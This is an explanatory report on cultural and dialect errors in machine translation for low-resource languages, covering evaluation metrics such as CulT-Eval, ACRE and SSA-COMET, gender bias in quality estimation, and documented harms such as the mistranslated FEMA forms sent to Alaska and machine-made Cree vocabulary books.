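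This is a good reason not to count every lost detail as a machine failure. But a translation that says "uncle" is still true, though vague, while one that describes a younger sister as ten years older contradicts itself, and one that adds a gas stove the cook never mentioned invents a detail. A human translator who doesn't recognise a word can ask someone or add a note, but a translation system usually produces a fluent guess that isn't marked as a guess.

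Some words are better left untranslated. An English recipe can keep the word "karahi", and a reader will learn what it means after seeing it a few times. The name of a ceremony may also be better kept if any English word for it would suggest a church service, and some communities would rather not have the ceremony explained to outsiders at all. However, this works only for separate words. A translator can't keep the respectful ending of a Tigrinya verb in an English sentence, and has to show the respect in some other way, perhaps with a title, or leave it out.

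### One variety for everyone

A translation can be factually accurate but use the wrong variety of a language. Romansh, a language of the Swiss Alps with 40,000 to 60,000 speakers, has five regional written forms, some with traditions going back to the 1500s, and an artificial standard, Rumantsch Grischun, created for official use. "I didn't say that" is "Quegl ve jou betga getg" in Sutsilvan, the smallest regional form, and "Quai n'hai jau betg ditg" in the standard. Most Romansh text on the web is in the standard, though most speakers have at best a passive knowledge of it.

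Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, asked several systems to translate German into Sutsilvan. They then compared the output with human translations into both forms, using BLEU:

| System | Overlap with Sutsilvan | Overlap with the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.6 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17.3 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.8 | 16.3 |
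| The team's own NLLB model | 40.5 | 9.0 |

The last row shows that good Sutsilvan should score only about 9 against the standard. All three Gemini models scored far higher, so they were mixing in the standard or writing mostly in it. Native speakers also rated Gemini 3 Pro less fluent in Sutsilvan than in any other form. Gemini translated out of Sutsilvan nearly as well as out of the other forms, so it could read the language even though it couldn't write it.

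Developers have practical reasons to prefer a single spelling standard. In Central Kurdish, one suffix has seven spellings, and a system loses points if it spells the right word differently from the reference translation. *English to Central Kurdish Speech Translation* (2026) therefore describes converting the text to the most common spelling or the one the Kurdish Academy of Language recommends. Belarusian has two competing spelling systems, and *ReMova* (2026), which describes an English–Belarusian translator, covers only the official one. In one collection of Belarusian text that it cites, fewer than 10% of the examples used the main alternative. A small team could reasonably start with the spelling most people use.

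But if every tool starts there, the smaller varieties may never get one. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), a paper on Hakka, a Chinese language, describes how this could reinforce itself. Poor support could lead speakers to switch to a larger language and write less in their own, and later models would then learn from text that machines have already standardised. The paper presents this as plausible, not as a proven cause of minority language decline. It also accepts that AI could help people write more in a small language without making it much more uniform.

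### Armenian speakers and their fears

Haroutunian (2022) argues in *Ethical Considerations for Low-resourced Machine Translation* that the harm a machine translator can do depends on the community that uses it. Haroutunian interviewed four Armenian speakers in the United States, each speaking a different variety. The two main forms of Armenian, Eastern (about 3.8 million speakers) and Western (about 1.4 million), differ in grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Armenian also has two spelling systems. In early 2022, Wikipedia had about 291,000 articles in Eastern Armenian and 10,000 in Western.

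All four said that Google Translate wrote only Standard Eastern Armenian in the reformed spelling, so it consistently matched the speech of just one of them. The speaker of the Iranian variety, which is Eastern but uses the older spelling, found no translation tool that wrote it. Three of the four worried that improving translation only for Standard Eastern would reinforce a common belief that it is the purest or most correct Armenian. Haroutunian imagines that this could lead people in Armenia to mock refugees from Artsakh (Nagorno-Karabakh) for their speech, and the other varieties to slowly lose speakers. Western Armenians would feel that loss especially, because their language is one of the main parts of their culture that survived the Armenian genocide.

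The other main fear was that translation would become too good. All four had seen Turkish and Azerbaijani ultranationalists abuse Armenians online, and said the abuse had become much worse since the 2020 war over Artsakh. Much of it consisted of emojis and hashtags. Three of the four suggested, without prompting, that a better translator could help the abusers understand Armenian posts or write hateful messages in Armenian. Better translation would reduce most errors in kinship terms or recipes but make this problem worse. The risk would be much smaller with a better Romansh translator.

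Haroutunian presents both futures as deliberately dark scenarios, not predictions. The four speakers came from Haroutunian's network, were all under 35 and had spent most of their lives in the United States, so older people or people living in Armenia might have different worries. The speakers were also enthusiastic about better translation, which they wanted for learning vocabulary, following urgent news and talking to other Armenians. Haroutunian recommends planning for each language separately and developing other tools alongside the translator, such as software that detects hate speech in Armenian.

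## How can cultural errors be detected?

Automatic scores are a poor way to find cultural errors. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, the Guarani Mbya translation with "three of the jesus" instead of "three tapirs" got a chrF of 61, nearly twice the model's average. A correct translation that only changed "killed" to "slew" would have scored lower, at 58.

Researchers still depend on such scores because they cost almost nothing. Dhawan and colleagues judged their Aymara, Guarani and Quechua translations by chrF++ alone, but acknowledge that it may miss culturally grounded meaning. The choice of test sentences also affects scores. In *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), reviewers of FLORES+, a newer version of the FLORES benchmark, found that its sentences often contain names. A system can gain points by copying these names without translating the words around them.

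### CulT-Eval

*From Words to Worlds* introduced the CulT-Eval benchmark in March 2026. It has 7,959 Chinese sentences with English translations, taken from literature, folklore, film subtitles, news and official publicity. GPT-5 picked out candidate sentences, and trained annotators kept those with a real cultural expression, marked the expression, and explained its meaning in one sentence. About 32% of the expressions are idioms or other figurative language, 30% concern social customs and institutions, 20% objects, 10% nature and the seasons, and 8% religion.

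The researchers sorted translation errors into seven types. The last example below is invented, and the rest come from other languages where the same errors occur.

| Error | What happens to the expression | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | It disappears | A recipe loses its mortar and pestle |
| Literal translation | The words survive but the meaning doesn't | An evasive person has "dough in his belly" |
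| Wrong sense | It becomes something else | Ridge gourd becomes prawns |
| Neutralisation | A general word replaces a specific one | A father's elder brother becomes an "uncle" |
| False equivalent | A misleading counterpart replaces it | A karahi becomes a wok |
| Change of tone | The politeness or relationship changes | A grandmother gets the verb form used for a child |
| Over-interpretation | The translation adds an explanation or judgement | A ceremony becomes an "ancient superstition" |

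People then judged whether translations expressed the marked words correctly, and the researchers compared these judgements with automatic scores. The correlation was 30 for BLEU, 22 for chrF++ and 45 for COMET, where 100 is perfect. Even COMET therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the human judgements. The scores reflected omissions but mostly did not detect literal translations and added explanations, which keep much of the expected wording.

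The human judgements are also open to question. One idiom describes a person who "eats soft but not hard", and the reference translation is "amenable to coaxing but not coercion". The paper presents "better to persuasion than force" as an error that COMET wrongly rewarded, but many readers would accept that translation. The paper also doesn't report how many people judged the translations or how often they agreed.

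### How ACRE works

The same researchers designed a score of their own, ACRE, which uses the annotators' explanations:

ACRE = V × (αF + βC)

V is 1 if the translation refers to the right thing and 0 if it doesn't. F is fidelity and C is clarity, each scored from one to five. The weights α and β depend on the kind of expression. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, makes all the judgements.

The model first classifies the expression as either naming something specific, such as an institution or a tool, or figurative, such as an idiom. The translation must keep the exact reference of a specific term but can freely reword a figurative one. The model then checks the translation against the annotator's explanation and is instructed to use no other knowledge. A translation that fails this check scores 0, however fluent it is. If it passes, the model rates its fidelity, then its clarity for an English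 reader who knows nothing about Chinese culture. If the two ratings are weighted equally, a fidelity of 3 and a clarity of 5 give a score of 4.

For the Guarani sentence, an annotator would only have to note that "tapi'i" means a tapir. The "jesus" translation would then score 0.

ACRE's correlation with the human judgements was 68, compared with 45 for COMET. But the researchers tested it on the benchmark they had designed it for, and it used explanations that people had written in advance, which the other scores lacked. In a separate test on translations by one model, ACRE's correlation fell from 88 to 62 without the explanations, but only to 85 without the reference translations. Much of its success therefore depends on the explanations. Ordinary text doesn't come with them, so ACRE can grade a fixed test but can't monitor a translation system in daily use.

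Chinese is also a high-resource language that the judging model handles well. A model would have to handle Guarani to judge translations into it, but this matters less for translations into English, since a model can detect that "jesus" doesn't match "tapir" using English alone.

ACRE's clarity rating also conflicts with the list of errors. A translation scores higher for clarity if it explains a term, as in "Kang, a heated brick bed", but adding background that isn't in the source can count as over-interpretation. The preprint is also unfinished, and the tables meant to show scores for individual translation systems are blank.

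### Scores trained on human ratings

COMET converts the source, the translation and the reference into numerical embeddings and predicts the rating a person would give the translation. It needs human ratings to train on and an embedding model that covers the language. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) notes that most of the ratings used to train COMET are for European languages.

Embedding similarity can be a very poor measure of translation quality when the model was not trained on the language. In *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok*, Nyalang and Debbarma (2026) used a common embedding model to compare 24,999 English sentences with machine translations into Kokborok, a language of north-east India with about 1.5 million speakers. A similarity cut-off of 0.6 would have discarded 90% of the pairs, although the researchers found acceptable translations at every level of similarity.

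To extend COMET to African languages, the team behind *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (2023) collected ratings for 13 of them and used an embedding model trained on African text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSA-COMET*, then collected over 63,000 more ratings. The table shows how closely several scores followed native speakers' ratings, again with 100 as a perfect correlation:

| Score | Amharic | Twi | Emakhuwa | Average of ten languages |
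|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF++ | 44 | 50 | 41 | 49 |
| COMET | 55 | 33 | 20 | 34 |
| AfriCOMET 1.1 | 60 | 60 | 24 | 54 |
| SSA-COMET | 63 | 70 | 33 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 61 | 71 | 49 | 63 |

Ordinary COMET did worse than chrF++ in eight of the ten languages. The new ratings helped a great deal, but less for Emakhuwa, a Mozambican language that the embedding model had not been trained on.

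These results are probably weak evidence about cultural errors. To clean the data, Li and colleagues deleted translations that speakers rated in the top fifth but chrF scored in the bottom fifth, and the reverse. Some of those ratings were surely careless. But the sentence about the tapirs would also combine high overlap with a low human rating, so the cleaning probably removed some of the most useful examples. It also makes chrF look better in the comparison. The sentences came from news articles, and the team had left out those about war and anything that Gemini classified as potentially harmful.

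*AfriScience-MT* uses SSA-COMET as its main score but also reports chrF, because a large gap between the two can reveal fluent text that has strayed from the source. Using such conflicts this way seems better than deleting them.

Indigenous languages of the Americas have far fewer ratings. In 2025 AmericasNLP, a workshop on these languages, held a competition to design better metrics for translation from Spanish into Guarani, Bribri and Nahuatl. BLEU and chrF work poorly for such languages because many have no settled spelling and use one long word where English would use a sentence. One entry, *FUSE* (2025), compares sound as well as wording and meaning, so it should penalize spelling differences less. It was trained on 100 examples per language, while SSA-COMET had more than 4,000 for most of its languages.

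### Scores that prefer men

Quality estimation rates a translation without comparing it to a reference translation. Developers use it to filter training text and to choose among several possible translations, so a bias in the scores can pass into the translation system.

*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 quality-estimation models on English sentences that leave a person's gender open. Each sentence had a masculine and a feminine translation that were otherwise the same. Across eight target languages, most models rated the masculine version higher. Most also rated gender-neutral translations below gendered ones in the three languages tested for this.

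The differences were often tiny. With one model, the feminine version averaged 99.6% of the masculine version's score. But if a developer always keeps the higher-scoring version, a small but consistent difference will remove nearly all the feminine ones. Zaranis and colleagues found that feminine translations failed quality thresholds more often, and that choosing translations by these scores improved their general quality but made the output more biased.

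More context didn't solve the problem. When the preceding sentence revealed the person's gender, adding a translation of that sentence cut the error rate of one model, CometKiwi 22, from 28% to 19%. But most of the improvement was for men, so the model went from making slightly fewer errors about women than about men to making almost seven times as many.

*GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 33 language pairs, using English, Turkish and Finnish texts about occupations. All ten models analysed gave different scores to masculine and feminine versions. The scores favoured masculine versions most strongly for jobs such as ship's engineer and plumber. They favoured feminine versions for fashion models, child-care workers and midwives, but much less strongly.

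The size of the effect is uncertain. For one model, the paper gives an average difference equal to 104% of the model's score range, which is impossible. Neither study covers Amharic, Tigrinya or Afan Oromo, so it is unknown whether the scores have the same bias in those languages.

### Paired sentences, word lists and translation back

One way to find a bias is to write two sentences that differ in one feature and compare their translations, as Ghosh and Caliskan did with Bengali pronouns of respect. The method needs no reference translation, and a program can run it on thousands of pairs. However, it finds only the biases that someone thought to test, and a system that gets both sentences wrong in the same way will pass. Some differences also disappear in translation because the target language does not mark them. Basque, for example, does not distinguish "he" from "she".

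Word lists are good at finding words that should almost never appear. A search for "Jesus" would have caught the two obvious cases of contamination in the Guarani study, but none of the 12 possible ones. Word lists also flag harmless words, as when the Luo and Yoruba words for "worst" were counted as toxic. And they can't detect an ordinary word used with the wrong meaning, such as the Hindi word for a father's mother used for a mother's mother.

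People who can't read a language often translate the output back into their own. This exposes large changes of meaning, but it can hide cultural errors. If a system uses the wrong Hindi word for someone's grandmother, the translation back may still be "grandmother". Translating back can also make a correct translation look wrong. The correct Basque for "she is a doctor" doesn't mark gender, so it may come back as "he is a doctor". The system that translates back can also add errors, as probably happened with the Maltese sentence about eye medicine.

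### Language models as judges

A language model can assess meaning, which word lists can't, and works much faster than people. With five rated examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well as SSA-COMET on the African languages. Asking it to mark errors before scoring made its ratings slightly worse. Another Gemini model rated the Moroccan idioms much as native speakers did.

But those idioms had been translated into English, and text in a small language is harder to judge. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) had language models and native speakers rate machine-written text in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The correlation between the models' and speakers' ratings was 0.46 for grammar and 0.33 for coherence, but only 0.16 for the correctness of the Bashkir, which could be due to chance. On correctness, the model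 judges ranked GPT-2 above a much larger and newer Russian model, while the speakers did the opposite. The study tested writing, not translation, but a model that can't recognise good Bashkir is unlikely to notice an odd word for a ceremony.

The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that LLM judges can also favour long answers or their own output, and sometimes rely on prior knowledge instead of the reference they were given. Ignoring the reference would undermine a method like ACRE, which depends on the judge following the annotator's explanation. The review recommends checking a judge against human evaluators separately in each language, and reporting who those evaluators were.

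### Reading by native speakers

Native speakers can find errors that nobody thought to look for. Pinhanez and colleagues report that people who rated 300 outputs of the Guarani Mbya translator trained without the Bible considered only 7% suitable for use without correction. Readers could not have inferred this from the translator's average BLEU score of 11.

The main drawback of human evaluation is the amount of work. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) used 500 passages from *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel, with translations by eight models and one human. Rating everything would have required 22,500 scores from each person. The researchers therefore gave each member of a group a quarter of the passages, and hid which translation was human. This is a sensible compromise, but because only one person per group rated each passage,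 it can't show where members of the same group would disagree. For endangered languages, *Neural Machine Translation for the Indigenous Languages of the Americas* (2023) warns that bilingual speakers may be impossible to find.

Speakers of a language can also miss a bias that shows up only in a count over many sentences, because translating "doctor" as "he" in a single sentence is plausible. Careful reading is therefore the best way to find a translation that misrepresents a ceremony or a kitchen, while paired sentences are better for finding a masculine default.

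The instructions given to raters also matter. Raters usually score only whether a translation keeps the meaning and reads naturally, not whether it insults or misrepresents anyone. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two closely related languages of Namibia and Angola, uses only the same two criteria. It would have 5 to 10 native speakers rate 50 translations in each language, many more raters than usual. They would come from about 40 volunteers already involved in the project, and the plan acknowledges that they may be too favourable.

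### When speakers disagree

Nyalang and Debbarma had three people rate 50 Kokborok translations: a linguist, a native speaker who researches the language, and a native speaker with no such training. The two specialists agreed well, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The untrained speaker's agreement with them was between 0.00 and 0.13. The researchers attribute this to how non-experts use rating scales. They may be right, since the usual version of this measure counts ratings of 3 and 4 as a complete disagreement. But the specialists may also share an academic idea of correct Kokborok that ordinary speakers don't. One untrained speaker rating 50 sentences is too little data to distinguish these explanations.

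Li and colleagues had two trained native speakers rate the same 300 translations in each language. The correlation between their ratings was 77 for Twi and only 11 for Zulu, perhaps partly because the Zulu translations were generally good, which left smaller differences to rank. The team left Zulu out of its final test. It had also chosen raters partly because they agreed with each other on a trial. This helps to exclude careless raters but can exclude someone who notices an offence that others miss.

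Formal qualifications are not enough to decide who should judge a translation. Li and colleagues required at least a bachelor's degree, and Meta required the translators of its benchmark for *No Language Left Behind* to be educated in their native language and highly fluent in English. People with these qualifications are well suited to comparing a translation with its original. But an elder who knows little English may know far more about a ceremony. The elder could judge a translation into the community's language if someone explained the original aloud.

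### Auditing tools in Hawaiʻi

Public schools in Hawaiʻi must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many teachers now use AI to prepare lessons. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 teachers from two elementary schools on Oʻahu to design tools for checking AI output. The workshops covered generative AI in general, but some teachers used it to translate into Hawaiian. They complained of missing ʻokina (the mark for a Hawaiian consonant) and of phrases that nobody would write in a letter. One noticed that ChatGPT had mixed up two traditional stories about Maui, an error that only someone who knew both could have caught.

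The teachers proposed three kinds of tool. One would show where a claim comes from, including who taught the author. They explained that proverbs and stories often have no single correct version, so whether to trust one depends on who taught it. A second would show whose perspectives a text includes and leaves out. A third would let teachers and students flag a problem and give a reason.

Zhao and colleagues designed a browser extension that combines source tracing and flagging. A teacher who is unsure about an output could look up earlier reports or pass the output to a more experienced member of the community, and the reports would stay on a locally controlled system. The extension remains a design, and tracing a model's sentence to its source is an unsolved technical problem. Flagging would be the most useful part for translation, because a reader can compare the output with the original.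 A display of missing perspectives would help less, since a translation should keep the perspective of the original.

The workshops also showed that detecting errors depends heavily on who takes part. Most participants found an AI-written maths problem about picking pineapples offensive, because pineapple plantations were part of Hawaiʻi's colonisation, but some in one workshop saw no bias in it. The participants in that workshop had also never heard of the ʻohe kāpala, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, so when they saw AI images that misrepresented it, a vote among them could not have detected the error. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop rejected the images at once, and said that many teachers new to the islands would use them without questioning them.

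The 22 participants were volunteers, nearly all of whom had already used AI, and none were students or cultural practitioners. Still, the stamp case is a good argument against averaging everyone's ratings. Zhao and colleagues recommend giving more weight to people who know the culture well and recording the reasons for disagreements. They also warn that this could leave most of the checking to a few people in a marginalised community.

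## What harm have bad translations done to language communities?

Bad translations in small languages have insulted people, wasted public money and misled buyers of language books. At least one edition of Wikipedia has closed partly because of them. There is less evidence for the larger harms that people fear, such as a machine's mistakes becoming part of the language itself. The best-known case probably didn't involve machine translation.

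### The disaster forms sent to Alaska

In September 2022 the remains of Typhoon Merbok hit the west coast of Alaska. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) hired a Californian company, Accent on Languages, to translate instructions for claiming aid into two Indigenous languages, Yugtun (Central Yup'ik) and Iñupiaq. About 10,000 people in the region learn Yugtun before English, and Iñupiaq has about 3,000 speakers further north.

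KYUK, a public radio station in Bethel, Alaska, first reported the mistranslations in January 2023 in *Lost in Translation*. Its translator, Julia Jimmie, could not make sense of the Yugtun text. "State News Desk" was translated as a sentence about a dog running away from a curtain, and information about business loans became a remark about drawing a line on the ice. A brochure meant to be in Iñupiaq used the script of Inuktitut, a language of Canada, and Inuktitut speakers could not understand it either.

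*Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, by the First Peoples' Cultural Council (a public corporation in British Columbia), the Endangered Languages Project and Pine, describes these texts as "believed to be AI-translated". It cites KYUK's report, which doesn't mention AI. In that report, the linguist Gary Holton says that whoever produced the Yugtun lifted whole phrases from folklore collected in the Russian Far East. *'Your husband is a polar bear, skinny'* (Thiessen, 2023) identifies the source as a 2011 edition of interviews that Ekaterina Rubtsova recorded in the 1940s. Holton found one matching phrase after another in the book, which was on the Alaska Native Language Center's website.

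A machine might still have produced the copied text, because the translation models that Cavalin and colleagues trained on the New Testament also reproduced whole verses from it. But a model would need to have learned most of its Yup'ik from this one book, and a person pasting from the file is a much simpler explanation. The company's chief executive never explained what had happened.

FEMA took the documents off its website and hired an Alaskan company instead. Accent on Languages refunded the $3,385 it had billed for the two languages, according to High Country News' *How Alaska Natives are underserved by emergency translation services*. (KYUK's first report gave $27,800, which FEMA had agreed to pay but never paid in full.) A civil rights office in the Department of Homeland Security then began investigating how FEMA works with Alaska Native communities. KYUK's *FEMA under civil rights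 investigation* (2023) also found that FEMA had opened nearly $480,000 in other contracts with Accent on Languages since September 2022, despite saying it was "no longer working" with the company.

FEMA said no one had lost aid because of the errors, and a state official said they had caused no delays. Many residents could read the English version with difficulty, and people could also register in person or by phone. But these assurances are weaker than they sound, because a count of refused claims would not include applicants who gave up on an unreadable form.

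The offense these translations caused is better documented. Tara Sweeney, an Iñupiaq former federal official, told Thiessen that her mother had been beaten at school for speaking her language. Now the federal government was handing out nonsense and calling it an Alaska Native language. Holton was offended on behalf of the people in the book, whose accounts of their lives had been used as filler for a government form.

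The case still matters for machine translation because FEMA had no check that would have caught nonsense from a machine either. One of its spokesmen thought the Iñupiaq looked strange when it arrived, but he couldn't read it. FEMA told High Country News' *Can AI translate Native languages in times of disaster?* that it now uses only Alaskan companies for these languages and requires a second review of every translation. Speakers recognised the Merbok translations as gibberish at once, but a fluent translation with the wrong deadline would be more dangerous because people might believe it.

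Some translators feared roughly the same thing after the next big storm, Typhoon Halong, in October 2025. Prisma International, a company that combines AI with human translators, advertised for Yup'ik and Iñupiaq speakers. FEMA would not say whether it planned to use the company in Alaska. Neither High Country News nor KYUK's *Halong highlights questions around use of AI for translating Indigenous languages* (2025) reports a faulty translation from Prisma.

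### Language books by authors who may not exist

Machines almost certainly wrote a series of language books sold on Amazon. APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book* describes volumes with near-identical covers for learners of Plains Cree, Ojibwe and Blackfoot, priced at 45 to 65 Canadian dollars each. There was no trace outside Amazon of Thomas Bear, the supposed author of the Cree books. People who knew the languages complained on social media. When APTN showed Kevin Lewis, who teaches Plains Cree, a sample from a book of adjectives, he saw within seconds that something was wrong. Most of the words were mistranslated or invented, and Lewis said adjectives don't fully exist in Cree.

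Arppe (2024), in *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence*, went through the first entries for verbs and nouns. Five of the eight verbs and three of the seven nouns were entirely wrong. Some examples:

| Cree word | Meaning in the book | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| amisk | time | beaver |
| êkwa | thing | and |
| itêw | be | he or she speaks to someone |
| mîcisow | get | he or she has a meal |
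| niteh | want | my heart |
| nâpêw | man | man |

The eight verbs in the English column are "have", "do", "be", "know", "get", "go", "come" and "want", and the nouns begin with "time", "man", "way" and "people". These are some of the most common words in English. The sixth noun is "sir", and Arppe isn't sure Cree has a word for that. Someone probably made the books by taking a list of the most frequent English words and using software to translate it into Cree. If so, the books are also wrong about which words Cree speakers use most.

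The evidence that the software was a language model is strong but circumstantial. APTN ran one book's introduction through three AI detectors, which all rated it 100% machine-written, though such detectors make mistakes. Arppe asked ChatGPT for common Cree words and got similar nonsense. One answer correctly gave "mīcisow" as a verb for eating, but another gave it as an adjective meaning "good".

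Amazon removed the adjective book and several others after APTN contacted it. The Ojibwe books also disappeared, then came back under new listings. Anishinabek News' *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern* reports similar books for Inuktitut and Yurok, a language of California, and Arppe mentions others for Kannada, Sanskrit and Norn.

### What happens to learners

The people who buy such beginners' vocabulary books are often from families that lost the language, and they want it back. Unlike fluent speakers, who can dismiss such a book in seconds, they may not notice its errors. Anishinabek News quotes a warning that these learners may end up hurt and discouraged when they try to use what they have learned. The Cascade's *AI generating fake Indigenous content*, which summarises a report by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, says that AI has invented words in Halq'eméylem, a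 language of British Columbia.

The Council and Pine argue, plausibly, that false information does more damage where few fluent speakers remain. Someone who has learned that "amisk" means "time" will probably discover the mistake in their first conversation with a Cree speaker. In a language with a dozen elderly speakers, that conversation may not happen for years, and by then the learner may have taught the word to a child or put it in a lesson. The elders must then spend some of their limited time correcting it.

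No one seems to have tracked learners to see how often this happens, and there are no sales figures for the books. When APTN looked, the Cree adjective book had three reviewers, all of whom called it a scam. The known losses are therefore modest, consisting of some buyers' money and the time teachers and linguists spent exposing the books.

### Machine translations become training text

A bad web page can mislead its readers, as a bad book does, and also add errors to the next translation model. For example, someone uses a translation tool to write a Wikipedia article in a small language, and nobody corrects its mistakes. Developers then collect the article as training data, because Wikipedia is often among the few sources of text in that language. The next model learns the mistakes, and people use it to write more articles.

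The first part of this loop has already happened in Greenlandic, an official language with about 60,000 speakers. In *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a member of Wikimedia's language committee explains that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in twenty years. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Some of the nonsense came from early experimental translators and newer tools such as Google Translate. The committee accepted the proposal to close the site, partly because the text could misrepresent the language.

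Larger Wikipedia editions have more people to catch such errors. In *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia*, Holwerda (2026) quotes a report that editors had restricted a group of paid translators after finding invented content in their AI translations. An edition with one active editor can't do much checking of this kind.

*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 Wikipedia articles across many languages for signs that they were machine-made. It flagged articles that came from Wikipedia's translation tool or a bot, or whose recent editors were mostly bots. This covered 41.5% of the Swahili articles (44 of 106), compared with 13.3% overall, 15% in Hindi and at most 7% in most European languages.

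These figures don't measure bad translation. A careful editor can use the translation tool and correct every sentence, while text pasted in from Google Translate leaves no tag and escapes the count. Nor did the flagged articles make the editions noticeably more alike. If they had, leaving them out should have increased the differences in how the editions describe religion, but the average difference fell slightly, from 0.034 to 0.032. (It is an average over many languages, so it could hide an effect in Swahili.)

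The best evidence from outside Wikipedia is older. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* examined 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, from web pages collected between 2017 and 2020, and grouped sentences that were translations of one another. On average, a translated sentence belonged to a group covering four languages in the ten languages with the most text, and 8.6 in the ten with the least. Sentences that existed in many languages were also worse translations, which suggests machines produced them in bulk.

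Much of this text began as low-quality English, probably written to earn advertising money. The researchers traced some of it to articles on topics such as deciding to be happy and tips for new boat owners. A model that learns a small language from such pages may pick up its words but learn little about its speakers' lives.

The software that collects translations can make matters worse. The same study tested LASER, the embedding model behind the CCMatrix collection, on human and machine translations of the same sentences. LASER gave the machine translations a higher similarity score in all seven language pairs, by 2.8 percentage points on average. A program that keeps the closest matches will therefore tend to select machine-made text. The seven pairs involved only large languages, though, and the web pages predate ChatGPT, so the share of machine-made text today could be quite different.

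### Why a small corpus is more exposed

Suppose a language has three million words of human writing online, and a few enthusiasts add 4,000 machine-translated articles of 250 words each. Those million added words now make up a quarter of the language's online text. In an English collection of a trillion words, a million words would be one millionth of the text.

Rare words are the most vulnerable to bad translations. If human writers use the name of a ceremony correctly twice and translated articles misuse it 20 times, 91% of the examples are wrong. A system trained on them may then make the mistake every time, for the same reason that systems trained on text where most doctors are male translate every doctor as male.

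*Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) connects this to model collapse, the decline in quality and variety when models train on other models' output. With each generation, common patterns become more common and rare ones disappear. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, cutting a model's error from 0.1 to 0.01 with only human text takes ten times as much data, say 10,000 examples instead of 1,000. If a tenth of the data is machine-made, the same reduction takes 100,000. Developers of English models might find that much more text, but a community of a few thousand people almost certainly can't.

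This argument is theoretical. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that the most dramatic collapses come from unrealistic experiments in which machine text completely replaces the human text of the previous round. Developers usually keep the old text and add to it. Burkert and colleagues also found that general language models have been getting better at translation in low-resource languages, so any damage from the loop has so far been smaller than the gains from other improvements. But average quality could rise even if a few ceremonial words were mistranslated.

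The loop also can't start without a translation system, so languages that no tool supported were safe from it. But Meta's Omnilingual MT now translates into about 1,200 languages, including many where its output is poor.

### Could communities reject the technology?

One fear is that bad translations will turn a community against the technology altogether, but none of the incidents above did so. The nearest precedent, which did not involve machine translation, came in 2022, when the council of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe decided to expel a language nonprofit. Lakota elders had shared their knowledge with the nonprofit for years, and it had then claimed copyright in what they taught it and offered to sell the tribe textbooks of that material. High Country News reports this alongside worries that AI companies will do something similar with the work of Yup'ik translators.

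People usually object to something narrower than AI itself. Jimmie said she would gladly translate for FEMA, but had questions about working with Prisma. An Anishinaabe roboticist has built a robot that helps children learn her language, and a Choctaw computer scientist has made a chatbot that converses in Choctaw. The Council and Pine advise communities not to rush into AI partnerships, without advising them to refuse. They also report fears about software that imitates the voices of community members who have died. Some people would find this unacceptable even if the translation were perfect.

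### The cost of having no translation

Refusing every imperfect translation also does harm. High Country News found that in 2023 Alaska's health department offered no information in any of the state's Indigenous languages, though it had documents in Spanish, Russian and several Asian and Pacific languages. A federal judge had ordered the state in 2014 to translate its voting materials into two Alaska Native languages, but election observers were still reporting problems eight years later. Beyond Alaska, Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* estimates that mainstream devices and software lack support for over 6,000 of the world's languages, which leaves their speakers unable to produce much digital text.

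The benefits of machine translation are hard to document. Microsoft says it worked with the government of Nunavut, in northern Canada, to add Inuktitut to its translator and build a store of translations that the community owns. Prisma's website says it used AI to help a federal agency provide information in more than 16 languages after a wildfire. Both companies have a commercial interest in these accounts, and neither account shows how many people understood something they would otherwise have missed. Haroutunian's interviews with Armenian speakers are better evidence of demand, because the speakers wanted better translation for urgent news despite their fears about machine translation.

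Speed is probably the strongest argument for using machine translation in an emergency. Some of the Merbok translations reached FEMA up to two weeks late, and a machine could have produced a draft in seconds. If a Yugtun speaker had corrected that draft the same day, people would have had usable instructions while they were still deciding how to repair their homes. A vocabulary book has no such deadline, so there is little excuse for selling one that no speaker of the language has read.

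## Which technical changes reduce these errors?

Developers can change the text a model learns from, the information it receives with each sentence, or the words it may produce. Each approach has reduced some type of error that researchers counted, usually insults or wrong pronouns. Far fewer studies have checked whether these changes prevent errors such as translating the word for "tapir" as "Jesus" or dropping the respectful verb form used for a grandmother.

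### Filtering and rebalancing the training text

Costa-jussà and colleagues removed training pairs in which one side had more insults than the other, which cut flagged Basque translations by about nine-tenths. They also tried a harsher filter that deleted every pair containing a listed insult. This left the fewest insults, but a model trained without insults can't translate them, so a woman's account of what a policeman called her might lose the insult in translation.

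In *No Language Left Behind*, filtering training data for insults tended to improve general translation quality. But this filtering is riskier for small languages, where insult detection is less accurate. A filter that treats the Yoruba word for "worst" as an insult deletes good sentences. Filters for other faults can also delete good sentences. A better language identifier, for example, removed half of the genuine Oromo sentences from one collection.

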